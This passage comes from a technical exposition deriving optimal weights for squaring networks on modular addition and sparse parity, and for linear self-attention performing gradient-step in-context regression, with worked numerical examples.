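Substituting this for $u$, $v$ and $w$, with frequencies $j$, $k$ and $\ell$, turns the product into $p^3$ terms. Each contains the factor $e^{2\pi i(j+\ell)a/p}$, averaged over $a$, and $e^{2\pi i(k+\ell)b/p}$, averaged over $b$. Equally spaced points around a full circle average to 0, so these factors vanish unless $j + \ell$ and $k + \ell$ are multiples of $p$. Only the terms with $j = k = -\ell$ survive, one for each frequency. The frequency-0 term is the same for every $\delta$ and cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

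$$\psi(u,v,w) = \frac{2}{p^2(p-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{p-1}\hat w(-j)\,\hat u(j)\,\hat v(j).$$

A frequency helps only if all three lists contain it. For example, a neuron whose inputs are waves of frequency 1 and whose output is a wave of frequency 2 contributes nothing on average.

Since the lists are real, the terms for $j$ and $-j$ are complex conjugates. Writing each coefficient as a size and an angle, with $\varphi_u(j)$ for the angle of $\hat u(j)$, and adding the paired terms gives

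$$\psi = \frac{4}{p^2(p-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{(p-1)/2}\cos\big(\varphi_u(j)+\varphi_v(j)-\varphi_w(j)\big)\,\big|\hat u(j)\,\hat v(j)\,\hat w(j)\big|.$$

### Why one frequency is best

By Plancherel's theorem, the squared sizes of a list's Fourier coefficients add up to $p$ times the list's squared length, so for a neuron of length at most 1 they sum to at most $p$. This constraint doesn't involve the angles, so the best neuron makes every cosine above equal to 1 through phase alignment, which means setting $\varphi_u + \varphi_v = \varphi_w$ wherever the sizes are nonzero.

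It remains to choose the sizes $|\hat u(j)|$, $|\hat v(j)|$ and $|\hat w(j)|$. Let $z(j) = |\hat u(j)|^2 + |\hat v(j)|^2 + |\hat w(j)|^2$ be the share of frequency $j$. For a given $z(j)$, the product of the three sizes is largest when they are equal, which makes it $(z(j)/3)^{3/2}$. Because every frequency also appears as its mirror image $-j$, the shares for $j = 1$ to $(p-1)/2$ sum to at most $p/2$. So the problem is to distribute a fixed total over these frequencies to maximize $\sum_j z(j)^{3/2}$.

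If the total is 1, putting all of it on one frequency gives a value of 1. Splitting it equally between two gives $2 \times (1/2)^{1.5} \approx 0.71$, and splitting it equally among $K$ gives $1/\sqrt K$. For $p = 71$, which has 35 distinct frequencies, an even split over all of them gives only 17% of the single-frequency value. Even a 90–10 split between two frequencies lowers the value to 0.89. Splitting lowers the value because each frequency's contribution is a product of three sizes, while the norm adds squares, so halving a frequency's share cuts its contribution to about 35%.

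No split can do better than a single frequency. If the total is 1, no $z(j)$ exceeds 1, so $z(j)^{3/2} \le z(j)$, with equality only when $z(j)$ is 0 or 1. Morwani and colleagues reach the same conclusion with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

The best neuron therefore has one frequency $\zeta$, with share $p/2$ and coefficients of size $\sqrt{p/6}$. Its contribution is

$$\Psi = \frac{4}{(p-1)p^2}\left(\frac p6\right)^{3/2} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{27}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt p\,(p-1)}.$$

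Transforming back gives the weights themselves:

$$u(a) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3p}}\,\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi\zeta a}{p}+\varphi_u\right),$$

with the same formula for $v$ and $w$ and their own phases. The value of $\Psi$ doesn't depend on $\zeta$, so every frequency is equally good for a single neuron.

### Making all the wrong answers tie

A single such neuron can't compute modular addition. Its score for $c$ is $(u(a)+v(b))^2\,w(c)$, so the inputs only multiply $w(c)$ by a nonnegative number, and the same answer always scores highest. To complete the certificate, Morwani and colleagues have to combine best neurons into a network in which every sum has the same $g$ and all the wrong answers tie.

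They start from the cosine that peaks at the correct answer. Writing $A$, $B$ and $C$ for the angles $2\pi\zeta a/p$, $2\pi\zeta b/p$ and $2\pi\zeta c/p$,

$$\begin{aligned}\cos(A+B-C) ={}& \cos A\cos B\cos C - \sin A\sin B\cos C\\ &+ \sin A\cos B\sin C + \cos A\sin B\sin C.\end{aligned}$$

Two squaring neurons can compute each of these products, because $(x+y)^2z - (x-y)^2z = 4xyz$. The memorising network from Appendix D uses the same subtraction. For the first product, the two neurons have phases $(0,0,0)$ and $(0,\pi,\pi)$ for $u$, $v$ and $w$. All eight neurons obey the phase rule.

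This takes eight neurons per frequency, or $4(p-1)$ for all $(p-1)/2$ frequencies. With equal lengths, the scores are proportional to

$$\sum_{\zeta=1}^{(p-1)/2}\cos\frac{2\pi\zeta(a+b-c)}{p} = \begin{cases}\frac{p-1}{2} & \text{if } c \text{ is correct},\\[2pt] -\frac12 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

(The paper's appendix mistakenly gives 0 instead of −1/2 for the wrong answers, but the proof uses only the fact that they tie.) Every sum now has the same gap, so the uniform distribution satisfies condition 1. All the wrong answers tie, so $g' = g$. The network and the uniform distribution form a certificate pair, and $\Psi$ is the maximum margin.

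For $p = 5$ the network has 16 neurons. Their cubed lengths sum to 1, so each has length $(1/16)^{1/3} \approx 0.397$, and its waves have amplitude $0.397 \times \sqrt{2/15} \approx 0.145$. Eight neurons with amplitude $\lambda$ add up to $4\lambda^3\cos(A+B-C)$. The gap between correct and wrong answers is therefore $4 \times 0.145^3 \times 2.5 \approx 0.030$, which agrees with the formula for $\Psi$.

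Eight neurons per frequency are convenient, but six are enough. The outputs of six neurons with phases $k\pi/3$ for $u$, $4k\pi/3$ for $v$ and $5k\pi/3$ for $w$, where $k$ runs from 0 to 5, also add up to a multiple of $\cos(A+B-C)$. A network with $3(p-1)$ neurons can therefore reach the same margin.

### Theorem 7

The result is Theorem 7 in the preprint and Theorem 5 in the conference version by Morwani and colleagues. It covers networks with one hidden layer of at least $4(p-1)$ squaring neurons and no bias terms, with a prime $p > 2$ and all $p^2$ pairs as data. The maximum L2,3 margin is

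$$\gamma^* = \sqrt{\frac{2}{27}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt p\,(p-1)},$$

which is about 0.030 for $p = 5$ and 0.00046 for $p = 71$. Any network that reaches this margin has two properties:

1. Every neuron is a single-frequency neuron, with one amplitude $\lambda$ for all three of its waves and phases that satisfy $\varphi_u + \varphi_v = \varphi_w$.
2. Each of the $(p-1)/2$ frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

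Researchers still use the theorem. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), which studies arithmetic with some wrong labels, restates it as the exact solution for neurons that square their input.

The certificate so far produces only one optimal network, so the claim about "any" optimal network needs a separate argument. Suppose another network also has margin $\gamma^*$. Its average $g$ over all sums is at least $\gamma^*$, and its average $g'$ is at least as large as its average $g$. But no network's average $g'$ exceeds $\gamma^*$, so both averages equal $\gamma^*$. The network therefore contains only best neurons, every sum has a gap of exactly $\gamma^*$, and all the wrong answers tie for every sum. The first fact proves property 1.

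Property 2 follows from the ties. Since all wrong answers to a given sum have the same score, the network's output must have the form

$$f(\theta,a,b)[c] = F(a,b) + \gamma^*\cdot\mathbf 1[c = a+b],$$

where $F$ doesn't depend on $c$ and $\mathbf 1[c = a+b]$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Read as a function of $c$, the right-hand side is a constant plus a single spike, and a spike contains every frequency at equal strength. A neuron of frequency $\zeta$ depends on $c$ only through $w(c)$, which contains no other frequency. If the network had no neuron of some frequency, that part of the spike would be missing, and the wrong answers would no longer tie. Morwani and colleagues give a longer version of this proof with a three-dimensional Fourier transform.

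The waves that make up the spike have equal strengths, and each neuron adds to the wave in $a + b - c$ in proportion to its cubed length. Every frequency must therefore receive the same share of the total cubed length, $2/(p-1)$, though the theorem doesn't state this. The number of neurons at each frequency and their individual lengths and phases can otherwise vary, as long as the unwanted waves cancel.

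### What the L2,3 norm does in the proof

A neuron's contribution grows with the cube of its length, which matches the exponent 3 in the norm. One neuron of length 1 therefore has the same norm and the same total contribution as 16 neurons whose cubed lengths are each 1/16. This makes it possible to choose lengths and phases that make all the margins equal. Morwani and colleagues remark that their analysis can also find the best lengths for other exponents, but without the same flexibility to build the second half of the certificate.

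Edelman and colleagues call L2,3 the "natural" norm for squaring neurons, in the same sense that L2 is natural for ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron's output grows with the square of the length of its weight vector, so the matching exponent is 2, which gives the ordinary Euclidean norm.

The paper doesn't solve the problem for ordinary L2 regularisation, so its effect here is inferred from the same formulas. An L2 constraint limits the sum of the neurons' squared lengths instead of their cubed lengths. Two equal neurons then have length 0.71 each and together contribute $2 \times 0.71^3 \approx 0.71$ times as much as one neuron of length 1. L2 regularisation therefore favours a few long neurons over many short ones, for the same arithmetical reason that a neuron does best with one frequency. But a single neuron can't do modular addition, so the L2 optimum has to balance concentration against ties,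 and the uniform guess no longer produces a certificate.

The trade-off can change which frequencies the best network includes. Suppose $p = 13$, which gives six possible frequencies, and a network uses the same group of eight neurons for each frequency it includes. At equal Euclidean length, a network with only frequencies 1 and 5 has a margin about 5% larger than one with all six, although the wrong answers no longer tie. So the best network under L2,3 is not the best under L2, and the L2 optimum may well leave some frequencies out. Leaving some out would fit the small transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which relied on only a few frequencies, though its different architecture could also be the reason.

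### A perfect solution that the theorem excludes

The memorising network solves the task with squaring neurons and no waves. Its construction works for any table of answers, even one filled in at random, so it doesn't use the structure of addition. If squaring neurons needed waves to solve the task, we would learn little about margins from the theorem.

The memorising network passes several of the tests in the proof. All its sums have the same gap and all its wrong answers tie. It falls short only because its neurons are not the best ones. The flat Fourier transforms of its one-hot lists include frequency 0, which contributes nothing. When the three lists are equally long, a fraction $1/p$ of a neuron's squared length is therefore useless, and the rest is divided evenly among $(p-1)/2$ frequencies. Compared with the best neuron, its contribution is

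$$\left(\frac{p-1}{p}\right)^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{p-1}}.$$

For $p = 5$ this is $0.716 \times 0.707 \approx 0.51$, which explains why the memorising network's margin is 0.015 when the maximum is 0.030. The ratio of its margin to the maximum falls roughly as $1.4/\sqrt p$, and for $p = 71$ it is only 17%.

Morwani and colleagues write that such solutions "have lower margin and thus are not reached by training". Their theorem proves that the margin is lower, but it doesn't follow that training won't reach these solutions, because the theorems about implicit bias don't guarantee that this network reaches the optimum.

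### Gromov's earlier construction

The wave-shaped weights were already known, because *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gave explicit weights for the same kind of squaring network. Each neuron's weights are cosine waves of a single frequency. The waves for the two inputs have random phases, and the phase of the output wave is the sum of those two phases.

The construction works by interference. Squaring a neuron's input and multiplying by its output wave produces waves in several combinations of $a$, $b$ and $c$. The wave in $a + b - c$ has phase $\varphi_u + \varphi_v - \varphi_w = 0$ in every neuron, so these waves reinforce each other. The other waves have random phases, such as $2\varphi_u - \varphi_w = \varphi_u - \varphi_v$ for the wave in $2a - c$. In the sum over $N$ neurons, the amplitude of the aligned waves grows in proportion to $N$, while that of the others grows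 roughly as $\sqrt N$. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) repeats the calculation and shows that the output approaches the one-hot vector of the correct answer.

Gromov's solution is approximate and becomes more accurate as the network gets wider. Morwani and colleagues describe their network as a special case in which the chosen phases cancel the unwanted waves exactly.

The same idea works for more than addition, and $p$ need not be prime. Replacing $a$ and $b$ inside the cosines with $f_1(a)$ and $f_2(b)$ gives a network that computes $f_1(a) + f_2(b)$ modulo $p$, such as $a^2 + b^2$. Relabelling the outputs also applies an invertible function to the result. For $(a+b)^2$ this works only about half the time, because a square has two roots and the construction doesn't determine which one to use. Gromov found no formula for weights that multiply two numbers, although trained networks can learn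 to do it.

Gromov doesn't claim that his weights are optimal, and his loss function, the squared error between the network's output and the one-hot answer, gives no obvious reason to prefer them. The memorising network has zero error on the full table, so its loss is at least as low as that of the waves. The margin argument provides a criterion by which the waves are better.

### Sparse parity

Morwani and colleagues use the same method for sparse parity. The input is $n$ bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of $k$ of them. The network has to learn which $k$ bits determine the label. Its neurons compute $(u^\top x)^k\,w$, where $w$ has one entry for each of the two labels. Each neuron multiplies $k+1$ weights together, so the matching norm is L2,$k{+}1$, which raises the length of each neuron's weight vector to the power $k+1$ and adds up the results.

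There is only one wrong answer, so the proof doesn't need the class-weighted margin. The uniform distribution over inputs again serves as $q^*$. If $S$ is the set of relevant bits and $\beta$ is the part of $w$ that separates the two labels, a neuron's average margin is

$$\sqrt2\;k!\;\beta\prod_{j\in S}u_j.$$

To see why, we can expand $(u^\top x)^k$, multiply it by the label and average over all inputs. Every term averages to zero except the one that contains each relevant bit exactly once, and that term occurs in $k!$ orders. Weight on an irrelevant bit adds to the neuron's length without adding to the product, so the best neuron has none. The remaining $k+1$ numbers have a fixed sum of squares, and their product is largest when all of them have size $1/\sqrt{k+1}$.

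Theorem 8 states the result for networks with at least $2^{k-1}$ neurons. The maximum margin is

$$\gamma^* = k!\,\sqrt{2\,(k+1)^{-(k+1)}}.$$

In any network that reaches the maximum margin, every active neuron ignores the irrelevant bits, gives the relevant ones weights of equal size, and has signs that push the output towards the correct label. For $k = 2$, two neurons are enough. They compute $(x_1+x_2)^2$ and $(x_1-x_2)^2$, whose difference is $4x_1x_2$, and the margin is about 0.54. Morwani and colleagues also adapted the method to finite groups, where matrix representations replace waves.

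### Sums of more than two numbers

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended Theorem 7 to sums of $k$ numbers modulo $p$. Each neuron has $k$ input lists and raises their sum to the power $k$, the norm is L2,$k{+}1$, and the data are all $p^k$ possible inputs. The maximum margin is

$$\gamma^* = \frac{2\,k!}{p-1}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{p^{\,k-1}\,(2k+2)^{k+1}}}.$$

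For $k = 2$ this is the value in Theorem 7. For $k = 3$ and $p = 5$ it is about 0.0094. In a network that reaches the maximum, every neuron again has a single frequency and an output phase equal to the sum of its $k$ input phases, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

The proof for adding $k$ numbers follows the same steps. When a neuron raises the sum of its inputs to the power $k$, only the term that contains every input once can separate the right answer from the wrong ones. A neuron's average margin is then a sum over frequencies of products of $k+1$ Fourier coefficients. The advantage of using a single frequency grows with $k$, because splitting the squared norm equally between two frequencies multiplies the margin by $2 \times (1/2)^{(k+1)/2}$. This factor is 0.71 for two numbers, 0.5 for three and 0.35 for four.

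The width that the theorem requires grows much faster, as $2^{2k-2}(p-1)$. The cosine of $a_1 + \dots + a_k - c$ expands into $2^k$ products, and each product takes $2^{k-1}$ neurons. With $p = 47$, the theorem requires 184 neurons to add two numbers and 2,944 to add four. Li and colleagues note that a smaller width may be enough. They connect the exponential growth to parity, which is modular addition with $p = 2$. Earlier work had shown that one-hidden-layer networks need either exponentially many neurons or exponentially many training steps to learn parity by gradient descent.

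Li and colleagues present the theorem as explaining why networks trained by stochastic gradient descent tend to learn Fourier features, but like Theorem 7, it describes only the optimum. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) derives an explicit solution with periodic weights for sums of several terms, without an optimality argument, and compares it with trained networks.

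## The derivation for in-context linear regression

The derivation for in-context regression starts from the weights that von Oswald and colleagues constructed for a single linear self-attention layer. It doesn't need a margin or a norm, because squared error has a finite minimiser.

### The weight construction

Von Oswald and colleagues start from a linear model that predicts $Wx$ and measure its error on the $N$ examples in the prompt:

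$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N \|Wx_i - y_i\|^2 .$$

One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $W$ by

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top .$$

An attention layer updates tokens, so the construction has to express the weight change $\Delta W$ as a change to the data. After the step, the error on example $i$ is $(W+\Delta W)x_i - y_i$, which equals $Wx_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i)$. Changing the weights therefore gives the same loss as keeping $W$ and subtracting $\Delta W x_i$ from each target $y_i$.

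Their Proposition 1 gives weights that perform this subtraction, starting from a model $W_0$. The key and query matrices pass on only the $x$ part of each token. The value matrix computes $W_0x_i - y_i$, the starting model's error on example $i$, and a final projection multiplies the output by $\eta/N$. The layer then adds

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (W_0x_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top x_j = -\Delta W x_j$$

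to the $y$ part of every token $j$, including the query. If the query token starts as $(x, -W_0x)$, its last entry becomes $-(W_0+\Delta W)x$. Multiplying by −1 gives the prediction of the updated model. With $W_0 = 0$, this prediction is a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i^\top x$.

The proposition shows only that the layer can take a gradient step. With other weights, the same layer takes a step that is far too large or ignores the examples. Mahankali and colleagues proved that the gradient step is optimal.

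### Why the optimum is a gradient step

In their setting, the inputs $x_i$ and the hidden coefficients $w$ are standard Gaussian vectors with $d$ entries, and $y_i = w^\top x_i + \epsilon_i$, where the noise $\epsilon_i$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The prompt has $n$ examples. Two sums summarise it:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top, \qquad g = \sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i .$$

The vector $g$ is the direction of the first gradient step from zero coefficients.

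The best possible prediction for this data comes from ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. Its solution is $\hat w = (S+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}g$. The layer's output is also linear in the query $x$, so it has the form $\beta^\top x$, where $\beta$ depends on the examples. The first step of the proof (Lemma 1) rewrites the loss as

$$L = C + \mathbb E\,\|\beta - \hat w\|^2 ,$$

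where $C$ doesn't depend on the weights. This holds because $\hat w^\top x$ is the average of $y$ given the prompt, so any deviation from it adds its own square to the error. Averaging $\big((\beta-\hat w)^\top x\big)^2$ over standard Gaussian queries gives $\|\beta-\hat w\|^2$.

So the layer should get as close to ridge regression as it can. It can't match it, because $\hat w$ requires a matrix inverse. For example $i$, the value is some linear combination $a^\top x_i + \alpha y_i$, and the score is $(Dx_i + y_i b)^\top x$, where the vectors $a$ and $b$, the number $\alpha$ and the matrix $D$ come from the layer's weights. Multiplying value and score and adding over the examples gives

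$$\beta = \underbrace{DSa + \alpha\Big(\sum_i y_i^2\Big) b}_{\text{even in } y} + \underbrace{Bg}_{\text{odd in } y}, \qquad B = \alpha D + b\,a^\top .$$

Two symmetries of the data then determine the best weights. The first is a change of sign. Reversing the signs of $w$ and all the noise gives an equally likely prompt in which every $y_i$ has the opposite sign. This reverses $g$ and $\hat w$ but leaves the even terms unchanged, so on average the even terms are uncorrelated with what the layer is trying to match. They only add to the error:

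$$\mathbb E\|\beta-\hat w\|^2 = \mathbb E\|\text{even terms}\|^2 + \mathbb E\|Bg-\hat w\|^2 .$$

The best layer must therefore make the even terms zero.

The second symmetry is rotation. Rotating or reflecting all the inputs and $w$ together also gives an equally likely prompt, and it rotates or reflects $g$ and $\hat w$ in the same way. The matrices $\mathbb E[gg^\top]$ and $\mathbb E[\hat w g^\top]$ therefore look the same from every direction, which only multiples of the identity do. If they are $c_1I$ and $c_2I$, then

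$$\mathbb E\|Bg-\hat w\|^2 = c_1\Big\|B - \frac{c_2}{c_1}I\Big\|^2 + \text{constant},$$

where the norm is the root of the sum of the squared entries. The minimum is at $B = \eta I$ with

$$\eta = \frac{c_2}{c_1} = \frac{\mathbb E[\hat w^\top g]}{\mathbb E[\|g\|^2]} .$$

The optimal layer predicts $\eta\sum_i y_i x_i^\top x$, which is the prediction after one gradient step from zero. Von Oswald and colleagues' weights with $W_0=0$ reach this optimum when their learning rate is set to match. Mahankali and colleagues use the same two symmetries in a different proof, which shows that $\mathbb E\|\beta-\hat w\|^2$ and $\mathbb E\|\beta-\eta g\|^2$ have the same gradient for every setting of the weights.

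They prove that every global minimiser computes this function. The expansion above also restricts the weights. With at least two input dimensions, the weights can give $B = \eta I$ and zero even terms only if $a = 0$, $b = 0$ and $D$ is a multiple of the identity. The scores then depend only on the $x$ parts of the tokens, and the values only on the $y$ parts, as in the construction. With one input dimension, there is a second solution in which the $x$ and $y$ parts swap roles.

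### An example with ten examples and five dimensions

Suppose $n = 10$, $d = 5$ and there is no noise. Ten examples determine five coefficients exactly, so $\hat w = w$ and $g = Sw$. The error of a step with learning rate $\eta$ depends on the averages of $S$ and $S^2$.

The average of $S$ is $nI$. The product $S^2$ contains $n(n-1)$ terms that pair two different examples, each with average $I$, and $n$ terms that pair an example with itself, each with average $(d+2)I$. Its average is therefore $n(n+d+1)I$, and the expected squared error is

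$$\mathbb E\|w-\eta Sw\|^2 = d\,\big(1 - 2\eta n + \eta^2 n(n+d+1)\big).$$

This is lowest at

$$\eta = \frac{1}{n+d+1} = \frac1{16}, \qquad \text{where the error is}\quad \frac{d(d+1)}{n+d+1} = \frac{30}{16} = 1.875 .$$

Always predicting zero gives an error of 5, and least squares gives 0. The more obvious learning rate, $1/n = 0.1$, would be best if $S$ always equaled its average, but it gives an error of 3. The best rate is smaller because $S$ varies from prompt to prompt, and a large step amplifies that variation.

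The optimal layer thus leaves 37.5% of the variance unexplained on a problem that an unconstrained method solves perfectly. Adding examples reduces the error slowly. The layer needs prompts of 594 examples to bring the error down to 0.05, while least squares needs only five. The architecture largely determines the algorithm here, so someone who solved for the best predictor without the architectural constraint would predict the wrong one. The same formula shows that a single step of this kind cannot explain the performance of the 12-layer transformer that Garg and colleagues trained. In 20 dimensions with 40 examples, the best step still leaves 34% of the variance unexplained, whereas their transformer stayed close to least squares.

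Noise narrows the gap. With $\sigma^2 = 5$, where the noise is as large as the signal, the same calculation gives the layer an error of 2.62, not counting the noise in the query's own answer, while the best possible error is 1.67. When $\sigma^2$ is very large, $(S+\sigma^2I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\sigma^2$, and ridge regression becomes a single gradient step. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (2023) proves that the optimal layer's average error can come close to that of the best ridge regression in suitable regimes, provided that training and test prompts have similar lengths. The noiseless example shows that similar lengths aren't sufficient.

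### Inputs with unequal variances

The rotation argument fails if the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Since $S/n$ is close to $\Sigma$ for long prompts, a plain gradient step predicts roughly a multiple of $x^\top\Sigma w$ instead of $x^\top w$. If two input coordinates have variances 4 and 0.25, the step gives the first coefficient 16 times too much weight relative to the second, and no learning rate can correct that.

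The remedy is preconditioning, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix $A$ before the step. The layer can store $A$ in its key and query weights. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, derived the best $A$ for noiseless data whose hidden coefficients are standard Gaussian. The prediction is $x^\top A(S/n)w$, and minimising its average squared error over $A$ gives the condition $A\,\mathbb E[(S/n)^2] = \mathbb E[S/n]$. The two averages follow from the same counting of pairs as before, and the solution is

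$$A = \Big(\frac{n+1}{n}\,\Sigma + \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{n}\,I\Big)^{-1},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the sum of the variances. For equal variances of 1 this reduces to the learning rate in the worked example.

As prompts get longer, $A$ approaches $\Sigma^{-1}$, which exactly undoes the distortion. In shorter prompts, the second term acts as a regulariser. For variances of 4 and 0.25, $\Sigma^{-1}$ has entries 0.25 and 4, but the best $A$ for ten examples has entries 0.21 and 1.43. The input with the small variance contributes little to $y$, so ten examples give a poor estimate of its coefficient, and the layer predicts better by correcting that estimate only partly.

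Mahankali and colleagues make a different assumption and get a different matrix. They draw the hidden coefficients with covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, so that inputs with small variance have proportionally larger coefficients and every direction contributes equally to $y$. Writing $x_i = \Sigma^{1/2}u_i$ turns this into the original problem with standard Gaussian inputs $u_i$. The optimal layer takes a plain gradient step in terms of $u_i$, which in terms of $x_i$ is

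$$\eta\sum_i y_i\,x_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}x .$$

Here the preconditioner is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$ for prompts of any length. The predicted algorithm therefore depends on how the hidden coefficients vary as well as on the inputs, and comparing trained weights with the theory requires knowing both.

### Prompts that differ from the training prompts

The preconditioner and learning rate are part of the weights, so the layer can't adjust them to a new kind of prompt. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) worked out the consequences for a layer that divides its sum by the number of examples.

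In the worked example, this layer multiplies the average of $y_ix_i$ by 10/16, a factor suited to prompts of ten examples. If the test prompts have 100 examples, the error falls from 1.875 to 0.82. It never falls below 0.70, however long the prompt, because the layer still shrinks its estimate by 10/16. A layer that adds up the examples' contributions without dividing by the number of examples, such as the one in Mahankali and colleagues' analysis, overshoots about sixfold on 100 examples, and its error is around 150.

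The layer also fails when the scale of the inputs changes. Suppose the test inputs are twice as large as in training, so their variance is 4 instead of 1. With a long prompt, the layer from the worked example predicts 4 × 10/16 = 2.5 times the correct answer. Least squares would still be exact, so a researcher could tell the two algorithms apart from inputs and outputs alone by rescaling the inputs. Zhang and colleagues found that training on prompts with many different covariances doesn't fix this for a single linear layer, although larger transformers with softmax did better.

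Other changes do little harm. The layer still predicts well when the query comes from a different distribution than the examples, if the prompt is long. Zhang and colleagues proved that when the relation between $x$ and $y$ in a test prompt is not linear, the error approaches that of the best linear predictor as training and test prompts get longer.

### Nonlinear targets and nonlinear attention

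Mahankali and colleagues also examined whether training on nonlinear relations produces a different algorithm. They considered prompts with $y_i = f(x_i) + \epsilon_i$, where each prompt has its own function $f$. They assumed that the distribution of $f$ stays the same when the inputs are rotated and when $f$ changes sign. Randomly drawn neural networks of any depth and width satisfy this assumption if the weights in their first and last layers are independent standard Gaussians.

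The optimal layer still predicts $\eta\sum_i y_ix_i^\top x$, though possibly with a different $\eta$. The proof replaces $\hat w$ with the best linear predictor given the prompt, then repeats the two symmetry arguments, neither of which needs $f$ to be linear. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that the solution likely keeps this form because the architecture prevents the layer from using more complex structure in the targets.

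The result does not establish how useful the step is. Suppose $f(x)$ is either $\|x\|$ or $-\|x\|$, with equal probability. This family has both symmetries, but no linear function of $x$ helps to predict $f(x)$, so the best $\eta$ is 0 and the optimal layer does not use its examples. The proof also depends on the symmetries. If the hidden coefficients had a known nonzero average, for instance, the even terms in $\beta$ could carry information about it, and the proof would no longer rule them out.

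Ahn and colleagues changed the attention function instead of the targets. They applied a ReLU to every score and kept standard Gaussian data. Under one extra restriction on the weights, the optimal weights are the same as before up to scale, with a multiple of the identity in the key and query weights. But the layer no longer implements an ordinary gradient step, because the ReLU removes every example whose inner product with the query has the wrong sign, which is about half of them. For ten examples in five dimensions, their formula for the optimal weights implies an error of 2.83, compared with 1.875 without the ReLU.

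### Several layers

A second layer can take a second step. Ahn and colleagues show this for a stack of layers in which each one adds its output to the tokens it received. They restrict the weights so that layer $\ell$ can change only the $y$ part of a token and its scores depend only on the $x$ parts, through a matrix $A_\ell$. The stack then computes exactly

$$w_{\ell+1} = w_\ell - A_\ell\nabla R(w_\ell), \qquad R(v) = \frac1{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n (v^\top x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad w_0 = 0,$$

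which is preconditioned gradient descent with one step per layer. Depth helps considerably. For ten examples in five dimensions, the best pair of plain steps has learning rates of about 0.11 and 0.039 in the units of the worked example, and it lowers the error from 1.875 to 0.97.

Like von Oswald and colleagues' proposition, this result shows what the network can do. Proving that the best deep network does the same is harder because each layer's output feeds into the next layer's scores and values, which makes the loss a high-degree polynomial in the weights. For two layers and standard Gaussian data, Ahn and colleagues prove that diagonal matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$ give a global minimum, which corresponds to two gradient steps with a separate learning rate for each coordinate. But the proof compares only networks that obey the restriction and have symmetric matrices, so a two-layer network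 with unrestricted weights might do better with another algorithm.

For an arbitrary number of layers, their result is about critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. They take inputs with covariance $\Sigma$ and hidden coefficients with covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, and consider the family of networks with $A_\ell = a_\ell\Sigma^{-1}$, where each layer has its own number $a_\ell$. The proof constructs a path within this family that lowers the loss as fast as gradient flow would. Since the loss can't fall below zero, the gradient must become arbitrarily small along the path, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the gradient reaches zero.

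A critical point may be a minimum or a saddle, from which the loss falls in some direction. The symmetry of the data alone can produce a saddle, much as it traps the squaring network that starts with only frequency 1. Ahn and colleagues also prove that the loss can have several critical points, so one that implements a recognisable algorithm may not be the optimum.

They also trained three-layer networks under the restriction. The loss came close to 0 and the matrices approached multiples of $\Sigma^{-1}$, which suggests that the critical points are global minima among restricted networks. The experiment can't show that training would find the restriction by itself, since only the restricted weights could change.

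A further theorem lets each layer transform the inputs as well as the targets. The loss again has near-critical points with a simple form, in which every layer rescales the inputs to make the next gradient step more effective. For standard Gaussian inputs, the resulting algorithm is GD++, which von Oswald and colleagues had observed in trained networks.

### Gradient flow reaches the one-layer optimum

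Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient flow on one layer of linear attention reaches a global minimum, whereas the theorems for modular addition show only that training leads to a KKT point. Their proof assumes noiseless prompts with Gaussian inputs and standard Gaussian coefficients, and training that averages over infinitely many prompts.

Their layer merges the key and query matrices into one matrix and the value and projection matrices into another. It starts with most of its entries at zero, and the sign symmetry keeps them there throughout training. What remains is a number $u$, which multiplies the $y$ parts of the tokens, and a $d\times d$ matrix $U$, which determines the scores. The layer predicts

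$$\hat y = \frac1N\,u\,g^\top U x .$$

The loss depends on $u$ and $U$ only through their product $uU$. It is a convex function of that product, with a single minimum, but it isn't convex as a function of $u$ and $U$ together. Reversing the signs of both gives the same predictions, and halfway between the two settings is the all-zero layer, which always predicts 0. The gradient is also zero there, so training could in principle get stuck.

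The starting weights prevent this. Zhang and colleagues choose them so that $u^2$ equals the sum of the squared entries of $U$, and gradient flow preserves this balance because both quantities change at the same rate. So $u$ can reach zero only if $U$ does as well. When both are nonzero, a zero gradient means that $uU$ minimizes the loss. The theorem also requires the initial scale $\sigma$ to be small, with $\sigma^2 < 0.56$ in the worked example. With equal variances, this makes the starting loss lower than the loss of the all-zero layer. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so it can't end at the all-zero layer.

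Balance also determines how the layer splits the product between its two factors. In the worked example, training ends with $u \approx 1.18$ and $U \approx 0.53\,I$. Their product is $0.625\,I$, and dividing by the ten examples gives the learning rate of 1/16. For this starting point, the theory therefore predicts the trained value of each factor as well as their product.

The convergence result holds under narrower conditions than the optimality theorem. Zhang and colleagues left other starting weights to future work, and their proof covers infinitely small steps, not Adam. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) credits Zhang and colleagues with the convergence result and Ahn and colleagues only with finding the optimum. It also cites a 2025 comparison in which keeping the key and query matrices separate, as ordinary transformers do, markedly changed the learning trajectories.

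## Training experiments built to test the derivations

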